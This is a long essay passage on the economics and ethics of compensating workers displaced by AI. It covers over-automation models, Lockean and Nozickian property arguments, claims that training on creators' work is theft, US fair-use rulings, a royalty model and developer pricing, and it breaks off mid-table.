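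In that example, automation is bad for the firms as a group. With cheaper AI, some automation is good for them, but they automate too much. Suppose the AI costs $40 per task, so that each task saves $60 before the extra cost of automating it, which rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest tasks to $100 for the hardest. Each firm keeps automating until the extra cost reaches $55, its saving minus its own $5 of lost sales, and so automates 55% of its tasks. If the firms counted the full $35 of lost sales, they would stop at an extra cost of $25 and automate 25%.

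These figures depend heavily on what happens to the displaced workers. If they lost only 25% of their pay, like the long-serving workers in Pennsylvania, firms would automate 58% of tasks, though automating 47.5% would be best for the firms as a group. If the workers found new jobs at the same pay, the gap would disappear.

If displaced workers moved to jobs that paid $120, each automated task would add $10 to demand, because the workers would have more to spend. A firm would receive only a seventh of that gain, about $1.43, so it would automate about 61% of its tasks when 70% would be best. Competition would make firms automate too little instead of too much, and the right policy would be a subsidy. In either case, firms overlook six-sevenths of their effect on demand. Falk and Tsoukalas expect too much automation because displaced workers have usually lost pay in the past.

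Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees the paper as restating, in the language of conventional economics, Marx's argument that competition forces each firm to do what harms them all. Marx also wrote that dismissed workers stop buying, which causes other workers to lose their jobs.

In the first example, call centre agents spend half their wages on call centres, which is unrealistic. If they spent 1%, the lost demand would be 70 cents per task, not $35. The trap is therefore dangerous only if many industries shed workers together. In that case a central bank could cut interest rates to revive spending, which the model leaves out. Falk and Tsoukalas admit that their measure misses part of the benefit when better AI makes goods cheaper. They present the trap as a weakness in the economy, not a description of the present, which fits with US unemployment of 4%.

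Where the trap does operate, the developer is better placed than its customers. If it supplies all seven firms, it earns money from each of them, and the lost demand hurts it only if they shrink.

### What the losers can still ask for

Growth does require some people to lose their jobs, because a society cannot automate its phone lines and keep everyone answering phones. But it doesn't require a phone agent earning $40,000 a year to bear a $56,000 loss alone. The larger the gains from a new technology, the more easily the people who benefit could compensate those who lose, so stressing the size of the gains weakens the argument that the losses must go uncompensated.

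Opponents of compensation can reply that it has costs too. Taxes discourage useful work and investment, officials have to decide who qualifies, and some people will put off looking for a job. In the example with $30 million of gains, suppose that 30 cents are wasted for every dollar that reaches the agents. Full compensation then costs $28.6 million, and the system is still just worth installing. If the waste is 50 cents, full compensation costs $33 million, which is more than the gains. This is a good argument against promising every displaced worker full compensation, but it doesn't support paying them nothing.

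If Nordhaus's estimate applies to AI, a developer keeps only a few cents of each dollar of value its model creates, so it can't pay for everyone's losses without giving up projects that would benefit most people. But this is a reason to spread the cost among everyone who benefits, and the agents could accept that without giving up their claim.

People can approve of a practice and still think its victims deserve help. Vaccines do far more good than harm, but in rare cases one injures a child. Since the late 1980s, an American fund supported by a tax on each dose has paid for such injuries without requiring families to prove negligence. Parents can support the fund without opposing vaccination. The comparison can't prove that the agents have a similar claim, because a child has a right not to be injured and the agents had no right to their jobs. But it shows that "this practice is justified"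 and "nobody owes its losers anything" are separate claims, and that the second needs its own defence.

The displaced workers have cheap food because farm machinery displaced other people, which is a reason for them to accept that a machine may displace them too. But it doesn't justify letting the people who gain this time keep everything. Whether those gains create a duty to the displaced workers is a separate question.

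John Stuart Mill denied that disappointed competitors have any right to protection, but he saw no conflict between that view and a duty to help displaced workers. Marx unfairly listed him among the economists who thought that workers displaced by machines are automatically re-employed. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Book I, chapter 6, Mill agreed with Ricardo that workers suffer when employers spend money on machines that would have gone to wages, though he doubted that this often happened on a large scale. If it ever happened fast enough to do serious damage, he thought, legislators should slow it down. Even improvements that leave total employment intact usually throw some group out of work, and Mill wrote that "there cannot be a more legitimate object of the legislator's care" than people sacrificed to the gains of their fellow citizens and of posterity. He gave this duty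 to the government, which can tax everyone who benefits, and in that passage he asked nothing of the people who made the machines.

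## Do those who gain from AI owe those who lose?

Mill gave the duty to the government, but other philosophers have asked whether the people who benefit from a change owe something themselves, even if they did nothing wrong. The argument most relevant to developers starts from the fact that they own what they sell.

### The price of owning an invention

A developer can charge for its model only because others may not copy it. One popular defence of intellectual property rights draws on John Locke, who held that people own their labour and so come to own the unowned things they work on, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for everyone else. Inventors and authors seem to meet this condition easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* points out that writing a poem doesn't stop other people from writing their own.

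The philosopher Sam Duncan (2020), in *Labour‐Based Justifications of Intellectual Property and the Problem of Disruptive Innovations*, argues that the condition is harder to meet than inventors assume. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People own what they create with their own minds, provided that their owning it leaves nobody worse off.
2. Some inventions leave people worse off by putting them out of work.
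3. So anyone who claims to own such an invention must compensate those people, or the claim fails.

Duncan writes in *Intellectual Property and the Problem of Disruptive Innovations* that J. K. Rowling's novels pass the test because nobody loses much when other people enjoy them. The digital camera fails it because it destroyed most of the demand for film, and the layoffs at Kodak devastated Rochester, New York. An AI model that answers phones looks more like the camera.

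Duncan thinks owners also owe something to people whose labour merely loses value, so an agent who kept her job at lower pay would have a claim. He denies that a universal basic income would cover what owners owe. General taxes would fund it, so owners would bear no special burden, and he considers the usual proposal of about $1,000 a month too small.

The complaint about the amount is right for an agent who never works again, since $12,000 a year replaces less than a third of a $40,000 wage. But if she finds a job that pays 25% less, as the average long-serving worker in Pennsylvania eventually did, the payment more than covers the $10,000 a year she loses. The complaint about who pays is harder to answer. If a tenant owes rent and the government gives the landlord a grant for the same amount, the tenant still hasn't paid.

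Duncan chose Locke's theory partly because people usually use it to defend strong rights for inventors. If even Locke's theory requires compensation, he suggests, a more plausible theory is unlikely to exempt inventors. This argument is incomplete, because a developer could reject Locke's theory and say that society grants rights over inventions to encourage people to invent. On that view, the developer owes particular workers nothing. But a society that grants rights for its own benefit can attach conditions to them, including a levy.

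A more serious difficulty is that the developer's ownership of the model may not be what harms the agents. Suppose the developer gave up its rights to the model and published it for anyone to run. The call centre and its rivals could then automate their phones more cheaply, and the 400 agents would lose their jobs at least as fast. Yet because the developer would no longer own the model, Duncan's argument would not imply that it owed the agents anything. He could reply that nobody would have paid to build the model without the prospect of owning it. That may be true of the most expensive models, but economists still disagree about how much invention depends on such rights.

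### Worse off than what?

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, accepted a weaker version of Locke's condition. He thought that taking something unowned is illegitimate if it worsens the position of people who can no longer use it. Someone who finds the only waterhole in a desert, for example, may not charge whatever he likes for a drink. But Nozick expressly excluded the losses sellers suffer when someone else acquires materials, makes the same product and competes with them. The agents are in almost the same position as those sellers.

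Nozick also considered a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. The researcher has taken nothing from the patients, since the chemicals are still plentiful and the drug would not otherwise exist. A developer could say the same about its model. Duncan would have to answer that losing a livelihood matters as much as losing access to water. That is a reasonable view, but it goes beyond the condition Nozick accepted.

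Both versions depend on a comparison, and Nozick admitted that the right baseline is hard to fix. Take an agent whose dismissal costs her $56,000 in lifetime earnings. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* argues that Nozick meant to compare her position with a world that had no private ownership. Such a world would have developed extremely slowly, so even an unemployed American is probably better off than she would have been there, in which case the developer owes her nothing. But the philosopher G. A. Cohen stressed that the comparison must hold for each person, not just on average, so someone whom automation left destitute might have a claim.

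Other readers compare her position with a world in which nobody had acquired this particular thing. On that comparison she may well have a claim, but so would many other people. Joachim Wündisch imagines two logging businesses and a third person who, tired of high timber prices, claims a forest and starts selling wood. The price falls and the two businesses lose money, but few people think the newcomer owes them compensation.

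The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another baseline, which is how well off people were immediately before the acquisition. In its example, Ginger invents an excellent recipe for spicy noodles. If her noodles put the shop across the road out of business, its owner is worse off than before, so this baseline would seem to make her liable as well.

Because Duncan needs one of the stricter comparisons, he has to explain why a developer owes the 400 agents something when Ginger and the timber seller seem to owe nothing. His best answer is probably that Locke's condition protects people only from becoming *significantly* worse off, which covers an agent who loses her home but not a logger who earns a little less. But it would also cover a logger who lost his home, so Duncan's argument would apply to ruinous competition of every kind.

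Nozick's remarks on patents suggest a way to limit the debt. He thought a patent should last about as long as someone else would have taken to make the same invention independently. By the same reasoning, a developer might owe workers only for the extra time they would have kept their jobs without its system. If a rival would have had an equally good model three months later, the 400 agents could claim at most three months' wages, or $4 million in total.

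### Is it enough to have gained?

Howard Nye's *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards* (2020) describes a man, Andrew, who steals an orphaned baby's inheritance and adds it to his son Aaron's trust fund. Aaron knows nothing about the theft, but Nye thinks we should still take the money back from him if the child would otherwise die of poverty.

The beneficiary-pays principle holds that people who gain from a harm should help to put it right, in some proportion to their gain. This is easy to accept when the gain is stolen, but an honest developer's fee is not stolen. A hiker who takes the last room at an inn gains from the bad luck of the hiker who misses out, but owes him nothing.

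The principle is more plausible for a continuing practice than for a single event. A society that lets machines replace workers knows that it will keep hurting some of them, and it continues because other people gain. The losses are then a known part of producing the gains. America's fund for vaccine injuries is similar, since the tax on each dose falls on people who get the protection. This argument rests on fairness between people who share a system, and it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. But it applies to everyone who gains, including the callers, and not particularly to the developer.

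Nye's larger aim is to show that philosophers as far apart as Rawls and Nozick should support raising displaced workers' living standards. This is easier to show for Rawls, whose difference principle accepts inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Nye argues that automation has harmed poor workers most. Even so, a call-centre agent on $40,000 may not be among the least advantaged. Someone who has never been able to work is probably worse off, so under Rawls's principle the developer's money might go to that person first.

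For readers between the two, Nye describes someone who has to borrow and damage a billionaire's yacht to save a drowning woman. If taking the yacht without permission is acceptable, then so is a tax that prevents great hardship at little cost to the rich. The argument is persuasive for agents who face real hardship, but it doesn't justify compensating one who finds a slightly worse job.

Nye offers strict libertarians several arguments. One appeals to old injustices, such as slavery and the theft of land, which left some people's descendants poor and others' rich. Another is that governments funded much AI research with taxes that a strict libertarian must regard as stolen, so the workers who paid those taxes should get restitution. But this gives displaced workers no special claim, since workers who kept their jobs paid the same taxes. Only a small share of an ordinary worker's taxes went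 to AI research, too.

Nye gives the argument closest to Nozick's own views, using the example of five shipwrecked people swimming towards an island. Bill arrives first, claims the whole island and will let the others land only if they become his slaves, which nobody thinks he may do. Nye concludes that people who can easily save others from destitution must do so if their wealth traces back to an acquisition that left too little for the rest. He applies this to high earners who have benefited most from AI, which would include the founders and some of the staff of AI developers. He sets a minimum that nobody should fall below, and so asks much less than Duncan does.

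### Who keeps the gains?

If people should pay in proportion to what they gain, what a developer owes depends on its share of the gains. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates that American innovators kept about 2% of the gains from their innovations in the nonfarm economy between 1948 and 2001. NBER's summary of the research, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, reports that innovators can capture about 7% of an innovation's value at first, but their advantage wears off, so their share of the total value is only 2.2%.

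Economists have tried to measure the gains from AI by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without chatbots for a month. In one survey, 42% of users preferred keeping the chatbots to receiving $20, and 12% preferred keeping them to receiving $400. The average value was $98 a month. Avinash Collis multiplied that by 82.3 million users and twelve months to get $97 billion for 2024. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson compared this with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned in American revenue from generative AI. On those figures, consumers received about 93% of the benefit.

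The same team has since repeated the exercise. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) puts the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year, based on 115 million users and an average of $124.50 a month, but the median user would give up the tools for $11.40 a month. A small number of enthusiasts therefore account for most of the total, which would be about $16 billion if every user valued the tools at the median. People's valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, and the growth in total value came from new users.

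Developers have been earning more. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a newsletter article rather than a careful study, compares revenue of about $11 billion a month with consumer gains of about $14 billion. That would raise the sellers' share from 7% to 44%, though the revenue figure probably includes sales that the consumer survey doesn't cover. Revenue also overstates a company's gains because it includes money the company spends on chips, electricity and staff.

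If the developer pays in proportion to its share of the gains, it owes an agent who has lost $56,000 about $1,200 at Nordhaus's 2.2%, and nearly $25,000 at 44%. Neither figure fits her case well. The surveys measure what people gain from using chatbots themselves, not what a call centre saves on payroll. That saving goes to the call centre's owners until competitors buy similar systems, and then more of it reaches clients through lower prices.

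Trade can distribute gains and losses unevenly. Jaravel and Sager estimated that American consumers gained about $411,000 in purchasing power from trade with China for each job it displaced, in industries where average pay was around $40,000. Brian Wong (2025) cites this estimate in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice* and adds that the people who lost their jobs were unlikely to be those who gained most. An agent may benefit from AI too, but at the median value, a chatbot is worth $137 a year to her.

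If most of the gains go to millions of ordinary users, the principle that beneficiaries should pay supports a broad tax, which Duncan rejected. But it could still be right to charge developers extra, even if they don't end up paying most of the charge themselves. Collecting a few dollars from each user would be expensive, whereas charging a handful of developers is simple, and they would pass part of the charge on to users in their prices.

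### Or does the public owe it?

In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, Tom Parr (2022) treats losing a job to a machine as a risk that society should insure its members against. He asks what cover people would buy in a perfectly fair insurance market, where everyone had the same amount to spend, saw the same offers, and knew how common displacement was but not their own risk. In his view, a just society gives people at least the protection they would have chosen there. If one worker in a hundred lost $56,000 each year, full cover would cost each worker about $560 a year before administration, and most people would probably want much of that cover.

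Parr expects workers to want more than money. Most people also value their jobs for the skills they use, the colleagues they see and the respect they earn, so he thinks they would choose a policy that paid for retraining and helped to create new jobs. He bases this argument on what workers themselves want, not on a claim that working is better than not working, because he thinks a government shouldn't impose a contested idea of the good life.

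In practice, the premium for this insurance would be a tax that the developer pays along with everyone else. Real insurers charge more to customers who create more risk, and American states tax employers partly according to how many people they have laid off. Parr hides individual risks so that people don't pay extra for having few skills, which is largely bad luck. That is a good reason to protect workers from higher premiums, but not to protect companies whose decisions create the risk.

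In an article for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, Parr argues that it is unfair to tax companies for displacing workers. He imagines two identical start-ups, one of which grows by hiring people while the other buys machines. It seems wrong to him to tax the second more heavily for not hiring anyone, since people who never started a company didn't hire anyone either. He would rather raise taxes on all profits.

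The example is convincing about people whom a company never employed, such as the 23-year-old looking for her first job. It is less convincing about the 400 agents, who had jobs and had arranged their lives around them. The call centre may owe the agents something for dismissing them that a start-up wouldn't owe people it declined to hire. But this is a better argument for making the call centre pay than for making the developer pay, since the developer never employed them.

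A government could also tax automation to discourage it and save jobs, rather than to raise money. Parr thinks few people would choose such a tax in his insurance market, because it would raise the prices they pay and deprive them of machines that make unpleasant work easier. Moser (2021), in *Reflections on Justice and the Robot Tax*, also doubts that it is fair to deny consumers the gains, but mainly objects that the case for such a tax rests on dubious beliefs about the value of work. A tax that saved the agents' jobs would keep them taking 80 complaints a day, and many of them would not miss the job if they could have the same income and standing without it.

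These objections are weaker against a tax that only slows automation. A few extra years might let a 60-year-old agent reach retirement and give younger agents time to train while they still earn a wage. Parr himself makes an exception for automation that moves far faster than it did when he was writing. His other paper, *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation* (2022), concludes that we can embrace automation as long as we compensate displaced workers with new opportunities for employment. If AI destroys jobs faster than anyone can create them, we cannot meet that condition.

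Wong thinks Parr and others rely too much on the state. He applies the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which people following accepted rules together produce a result that traps some and enriches others. Nobody is to blame, because firms have no duty to keep workers they don't need and the workers couldn't control what happened to their trade. But everyone who helps keep the system going shares a responsibility to change it, including shoppers who buy the cheaper goods, investors in technology companies and governments that tax the proceeds.

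Wong says that people should act through the roles they already have, and that those with more power to repair or worsen the injustice should do more. Teachers can prepare students for work that machines do badly. Companies can move staff whose jobs are at risk to other positions, pay for training and offer placements to the unemployed. By that test, a large developer has more responsibility than almost anyone, because its decisions affect thousands of employers.

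The weakness of Wong's theory is that it can require very little of anyone. He compares some binding responsibilities to a citizen's responsibility to vote thoughtfully, which people deserve praise for fulfilling but no blame for neglecting. A developer that did nothing for displaced workers could therefore fall short of what Wong hopes for without giving the 400 agents grounds for complaint. He also accepts that companies have competing priorities, and he limits how much anyone must sacrifice. When everyone shares a duty and nobody can be blamed for ignoring it, the bystander problem is likely to return.

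Nwulu and Adepoju try to avoid this with a scheme that requires employers, workers and governments to act at the same time. Employers have to act because they decide how to use AI, workers because they live with the results, and governments because they can pay for training that companies underfund. A call centre that trains its agents to manage software projects may lose them to a competitor, so it trains too few, and governments can pay to train more. Nwulu and Adepoju report that the United States spends only about 0.1% of its national income on helping people back into work, among the lowest shares in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

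Nwulu and Adepoju's reasons for choosing these three parties don't justify leaving developers out. They rely on stakeholder theory, which holds that a company has responsibilities to everyone its decisions affect, whether or not it has a contract with them. On that theory, a developer that decides to build and sell a system that handles whole calls has responsibilities to the agents affected. Their scheme instead gives the agents a duty to retrain. They recognise that retraining is much harder for a 55-year-old clerk than for a 30-year-old professional whose employer already pays for AI training, but they still give the clerk this duty while giving none to the company that trained the model.

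## Does it matter that models learn from the work of the people they replace?

Edmund Cartwright later said that he had never seen a loom in use when he designed the first power loom in the 1780s, but nobody could have built a language model without examples of the work it was meant to do. A model can translate a contract because its developer trained it on huge numbers of documents that people had already translated, and it can write software because it was trained on code that programmers had put online. Translators, programmers, writers and illustrators supplied the material for the systems that now compete with them, mostly without being asked.

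Like AI models, some older machines copied workers. In the 1940s General Electric built machine tools that recorded a machinist's movements on tape and repeated them. But the company recorded only a few machinists, whereas AI developers have collected the work of millions of strangers.

Some of the people models learn from are losing work. After ChatGPT appeared, online adverts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21%, and image generators cut adverts for image creation by 17%, according to research that Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) cite in *Position*. A 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, found that a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators had lost work to AI.

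The dock and cabin cases didn't support the call centre agents' claim, because the agents had no right to their jobs. A translator does have rights in her translations, so if developers violated those rights, she has been wronged as well as harmed.

### The case for calling it theft

Trystan Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024) defends artists who accuse the makers of image generators of stealing from them. Developers train these systems on pictures and captions that software collects from the web. One widely used collection has nearly 5 billion picture-caption pairs.

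Goetze accepts that artists still have their pictures. Image generators can reproduce a training picture almost exactly, but they rarely do. Many users ask for pictures in a living artist's style. Stable Diffusion users, for example, found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to a request produced good fantasy scenes. Rutkowski says fewer people have been interested in hiring him since. But novices also imitate painters they admire, so Goetze doesn't base the case on imitation of style.

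The charge Goetze defends is theft of labour. One artist compared training to baking bread with wheat that robots had harvested from someone else's field. The baker has worked too, but had no right to the wheat. Put more formally, the argument is roughly this:

1. People own their labour, so they own what they make by working on things that anyone may use, such as language, ideas and artistic techniques.
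2. Using what someone else owns wrongs the owner, unless she has agreed to it or an accepted custom allows it.
3. Artists didn't agree to let developers train models on their pictures, and no custom allowed it.
4. So the developers wronged the artists.

Duncan also started from Locke, but he granted that developers own their inventions and asked what they owe in return. Goetze's argument challenges that ownership. Goetze extends the argument beyond pictures to ChatGPT and any other generative AI trained on people's work without permission.

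Even if the argument succeeds, the wrong is taking the work without permission, not displacing the worker. An illustrator who is busier than ever could complain about it as much as one who has closed her studio. A burglar who steals a plumber's tools owes him for the jobs he missed as well as for the tools, and developers would likewise owe the second illustrator for whatever work she lost because of the taking. But if developers had asked first, some artists would have refused and others would have sold them a licence, and the result might have been a slightly worse generator a year or two later. On that assumption, she lost a year or two of work because of the taking, not her whole career.

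### Don't people learn this way too?

An illustrator studies thousands of other people's pictures, copies some for practice and eventually sells her own, perhaps to her teacher's clients. If training a model on other people's work is theft, her education seems to be theft as well. The legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Jessica Litman have long argued that strict control over copying stifles creative work because such work depends on borrowing.

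Goetze answers that custom permits artists to learn from each other's work but doesn't permit developers to train models on it. Artists who post their work expect other artists to learn from it, but until recently most had no idea that anyone was collecting it to build image generators. Goetze compares them to people who post on Facebook to keep up with friends and then find that the company uses their posts to target advertisements. In interviews for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), artists made a similar distinction between tracing someone's drawing and using a base drawing that its maker had offered to the public.

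This answer has the advantage that it would work even if a generator learned exactly as a student does. Its weak point is the second premise, because the lack of a custom allowing something doesn't prove that people need permission to do it. Goetze relies on Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who hold that taking information from others is generally impermissible, as when someone secretly copies another person's notes. But those notes are private, whereas anyone may count the adjectives in a published novel without asking the novelist. Training a model is somewhere between counting the adjectives and copying the book.

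Artists who publish their pictures haven't necessarily agreed to let AI models learn from them. Some people argue that publishing a picture invites everyone to learn from it. That argument was weak when few artists knew about training, but it is stronger now because by 2026 an illustrator can hardly say that she didn't expect it. Even so, she can expect training without agreeing to it, just as someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked in a city full of thieves hasn't given it away. She also has little choice about publishing, since she will struggle to find clients if she keeps her pictures offline.

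It also matters that people formed these customs when learning was slow. A teacher who let an apprentice study her work risked losing a few clients to the apprentice some years later. An image generator can compete with every illustrator at once, which nobody had in mind when they let others learn from their work.

Another reply is that each person's contribution is tiny. An illustrator with 1,000 pictures in a collection of 5 billion has supplied one part in five million. If the developer divided $1 billion equally among the pictures, she would get $200. Leaving out her work wouldn't have made the generator any worse or saved her a single commission. But there would be no generator without the pictures as a whole. Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every bowl, couldn't excuse themselves by saying that a bean is small, and developers can't excuse themselves by saying that each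 contribution is small. The illustrators have a large claim together, but each one's share is small and doesn't depend on how much work she has lost.

### What American courts have decided

American law allows copying without permission if it counts as "fair use". Judges consider, among other things, why someone copied a work and whether the copying damages the market for it. As of November 2026, the courts hadn't settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

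Two federal judges in California ruled in favour of developers in June 2025, each on the facts of his case, as EconoTimes explains in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. When announced, the settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before lawyers' fees. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had made a poor case, but added that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

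The two judges disagreed about competition, the issue in these cases closest to job loss. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools create rival writers by teaching children to write well, and said copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. Justice Hankford had made a similar point to the Gloucester schoolmasters in 1410. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a school doesn't let one person produce countless competing books with hardly any effort. He thought flooding the market this way could make training unlawful. But even he was concerned with book sales and the incentive to write books, so his reasoning wouldn't help a translator of instruction manuals whose employer dismisses her.

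On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the first American appeal ruling on AI training, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in each case. ROSS, a start-up that has since closed, used them to train a search tool that found relevant passages in court opinions. Thomson Reuters said it had refused ROSS a licence, and that ROSS then got the material through another company and sold its tool as a cheaper replacement for Westlaw (Stevens & Lee, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, 2026). The court upheld the trial court's finding that ROSS's use of the headnotes wasn't fair use.

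It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. The judges stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, but lawyers expect other litigants to test the judges' reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. ROSS plans to ask for a new hearing, and OpenAI is still arguing in New York that training language models is fair use.

None of these cases is about job loss. Under American law, employers usually own the copyright in what their staff write at work, so Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes its editors wrote. If it trained its own system on the headnotes and dismissed the editors, the ruling against ROSS would give them no claim. The Anthropic settlement is similarly limited because it pays only for pirated copies. An author whose books Anthropic had bought and scanned would get nothing, even if Claude had learned just as much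 from them and she had lost just as much work to it.

### Two translators

Marta has translated 20 novels, and a developer trained its model on all of them. Jonas translates engineering manuals for clients who keep them confidential, so none of his work reached the model. But the model translates manuals very well, and Jonas loses all of his work, which paid $45,000 a year. Marta loses none, because her publishers and their readers care who translates a novel.

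Suppose the developer pays $3,000 for each book it used, and Marta gets a third of that after the author and publisher take their shares. She receives $20,000 and Jonas receives nothing. If the developer pays for displacement instead, Jonas gets the money and Marta gets nothing. Neither result is a mistake, because the first payment is for the use of something that belonged to Marta and the second is for the loss of Jonas's livelihood.

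If a model replaced both Marta and Jonas but had learned from her work and not his, she would have two complaints and he would have one. That doesn't mean she should get more help with retraining, since she wouldn't need it more than he does.

Jonas might also have a claim that the developer wronged him. Cornell argues that people who lose business because a competitor cheated have a grievance, even if the competitor cheated somebody else. If the developer can sell cheap translation only because it wrongly used Marta's novels and other people's books, Jonas is in much the same position as the limousine company that Uber undercut. This is the most promising way to connect the training to the job loss, because it covers displaced workers whether or not their own work is in the data. But it only works if the training was wrong. If the developer had bought licences for everything, Jonas would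 be just as badly off but would not have this complaint.

Paying for data might not help the 400 agents. Call centres often record calls to train staff. Suppose the vendor uses two years of these recordings to adapt its system to the call centre's customers. The best agents' answers would be the most useful examples, but the call centre would usually own the recordings, so any payment for them would go to the company that dismissed the agents.

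A legislature could charge developers for training data and spend the money on displaced workers, much as record companies once paid royalties into a fund for live musicians. It would then have to justify paying displaced workers rather than the people whose work the developers had used.

### When royalties cost creators their customers

Hazra and colleagues want developers to pay royalties for training data through collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates for many creators. Goetze doubts that royalties would be enough, because image generators work so fast and on such a scale that illustrators would still lose the chance to earn a living by drawing. This objection has little to do with theft, since a generator trained only on licensed pictures would take illustrators' clients just as quickly if it was equally good.

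*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which royalties speed up the loss of clients. In the model, a website like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock sells pictures by two illustrators, one better than the other, and pictures from an AI trained on both illustrators' work. The AI's pictures match each customer's taste exactly, but an illustrator's rarely do. The website sets one price for the illustrators' pictures and another for the AI's, and each illustrator gets a share of her own sales. Staying on the site costs her something, and if she leaves, she takes her pictures out of the training data and the AI gets worse.

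If the website pays illustrators nothing for training its AI on their pictures, the weaker illustrator stays only while her sales cover her costs. The website needs her pictures for its AI, so it keeps the price of the illustrators' pictures low enough for her to find buyers. If it has to share the AI revenue with the illustrators, she'll stay even if she sells nothing. The website can then raise the price of their pictures and move customers to the AI, which earns it more per sale.

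One of the paper's numerical examples, converted into dollars and scaled to 1,000 customers, gives these results. Illustrators receive 30% of the revenue from their own pictures, and in the last column they also split 30% of the AI revenue equally.

| | Before AI | AI, no royalties | AI, with royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an illustrator's picture | $27.50 | $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none sold | $55 | $55 |
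| Weaker illustrator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger illustrator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI's customers | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker illustrator's income | $1,000 | $500 | $7,600 |
| Stronger illustrator's income | $3,500 | $3,700 | $9,000 |
| Website's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |

With royalties, the two illustrators' customers fall from 398 to 75, even though the AI is no better or cheaper, but both illustrators earn much more. Customers are worse off because the illustrators' pictures cost more and the website charges as much for an AI picture as it is worth to them. The website is also worse off in this example, so it would pay royalties only if the law required it. It might choose to pay if staying on the site cost the illustrators more, because it would then have to give up more to protect their sales. The illustrators gain more than the customers and the website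 lose together.

As the AI improves, the website keeps raising the price of the illustrators' pictures until nobody buys them, while the royalties keep growing. The weaker illustrator ends up with no customers but 15 times the income she would have had without royalties. If Parr is right that people value the skills they use and the respect they earn, the illustrator may not feel that she is simply better off.

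The result depends heavily on illustrators being able to withdraw their pictures. That is realistic for a website that needs new pictures or has to renew its licences, but much less so for a developer that collected pictures from the web years ago. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a company with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect creators' sales. Royalties would then remove much less protection, so the model gives a reason to worry about royalties on websites that need new or renewed licences, but not a general argument against paying for training data.

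Other assumptions matter too. If customers have to work hard enough to get the AI picture they want, the weaker illustrator wins some of them back. If royalties depend on how much each illustrator's work improves the AI, the weaker illustrator's share may be too small to keep her on the site. The model also leaves out whether illustrators who no longer sell anything would keep making good new pictures.

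Both illustrators in the model have work in the training data, so neither is in Jonas's position. An illustrator whose work was not used for training would lose customers to the AI and get no royalties.

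## Can a developer limit displacement by how it prices and releases AI?

A developer that accepted some responsibility for displaced workers could try to prevent some of the losses instead of only paying for them afterwards. It could change the price of its model, when it releases it or what it builds with it. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, conclude that raising the price to protect workers would rarely be a good idea. In the case of the 400 call centre agents, a higher price would protect them by reducing the money saved by replacing them.

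### What a well-meaning monopolist would charge

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim to benefit humanity as well as make money. Lehr and Restrepo imagine a single developer for which this is true. It sells an AI that does a job exactly as well as people do. It can have three aims: profit, public welfare, and a stable labour market, in which workers' pay doesn't fall far below what it was.

A developer that wants only profit follows a rule named after the economist Abba Lerner. It raises its price P above MC, the cost of supplying one more unit, until

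(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales the developer loses if it raises its price by 1%. If customers leave easily, ε is large and the price stays close to cost. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number, M, that depends on the developer's aims:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

For a developer that wants only profit, M is 1. Concern for total welfare pushes M towards 0, where price equals cost, because at any higher price some people who would have paid the cost of the service go without it. Concern for stability pushes M up, sometimes above 1. Concern about inequality can push it either way, depending on whether the AI competes with poorer or richer workers.

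Suppose an hour of a person's work is worth $1 and AI can do it for 50 cents. Lehr and Restrepo set ε at 3 for the long run, once workers have left the occupation. The profit-seeking developer then charges 75 cents, a 50% markup on its cost, so its 25-cent margin is one third of the price. A developer willing to give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the whole economy has an M of one half. It charges 60 cents, a 20% markup, so its 10-cent margin is one sixth of the price.

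Lehr and Restrepo simulated these choices for 525 American occupations, assuming in each case that AI could replace the workers at half their cost. At launch, the AI competes with the people who do the job, so even a profit-seeking developer charges less than it will later. The results below are converted into cents per $1 of labour.

| Who sets the price | At launch, AI replacing low-paid workers | At launch, AI replacing high-paid workers | Long run |
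|---|---|---|---|
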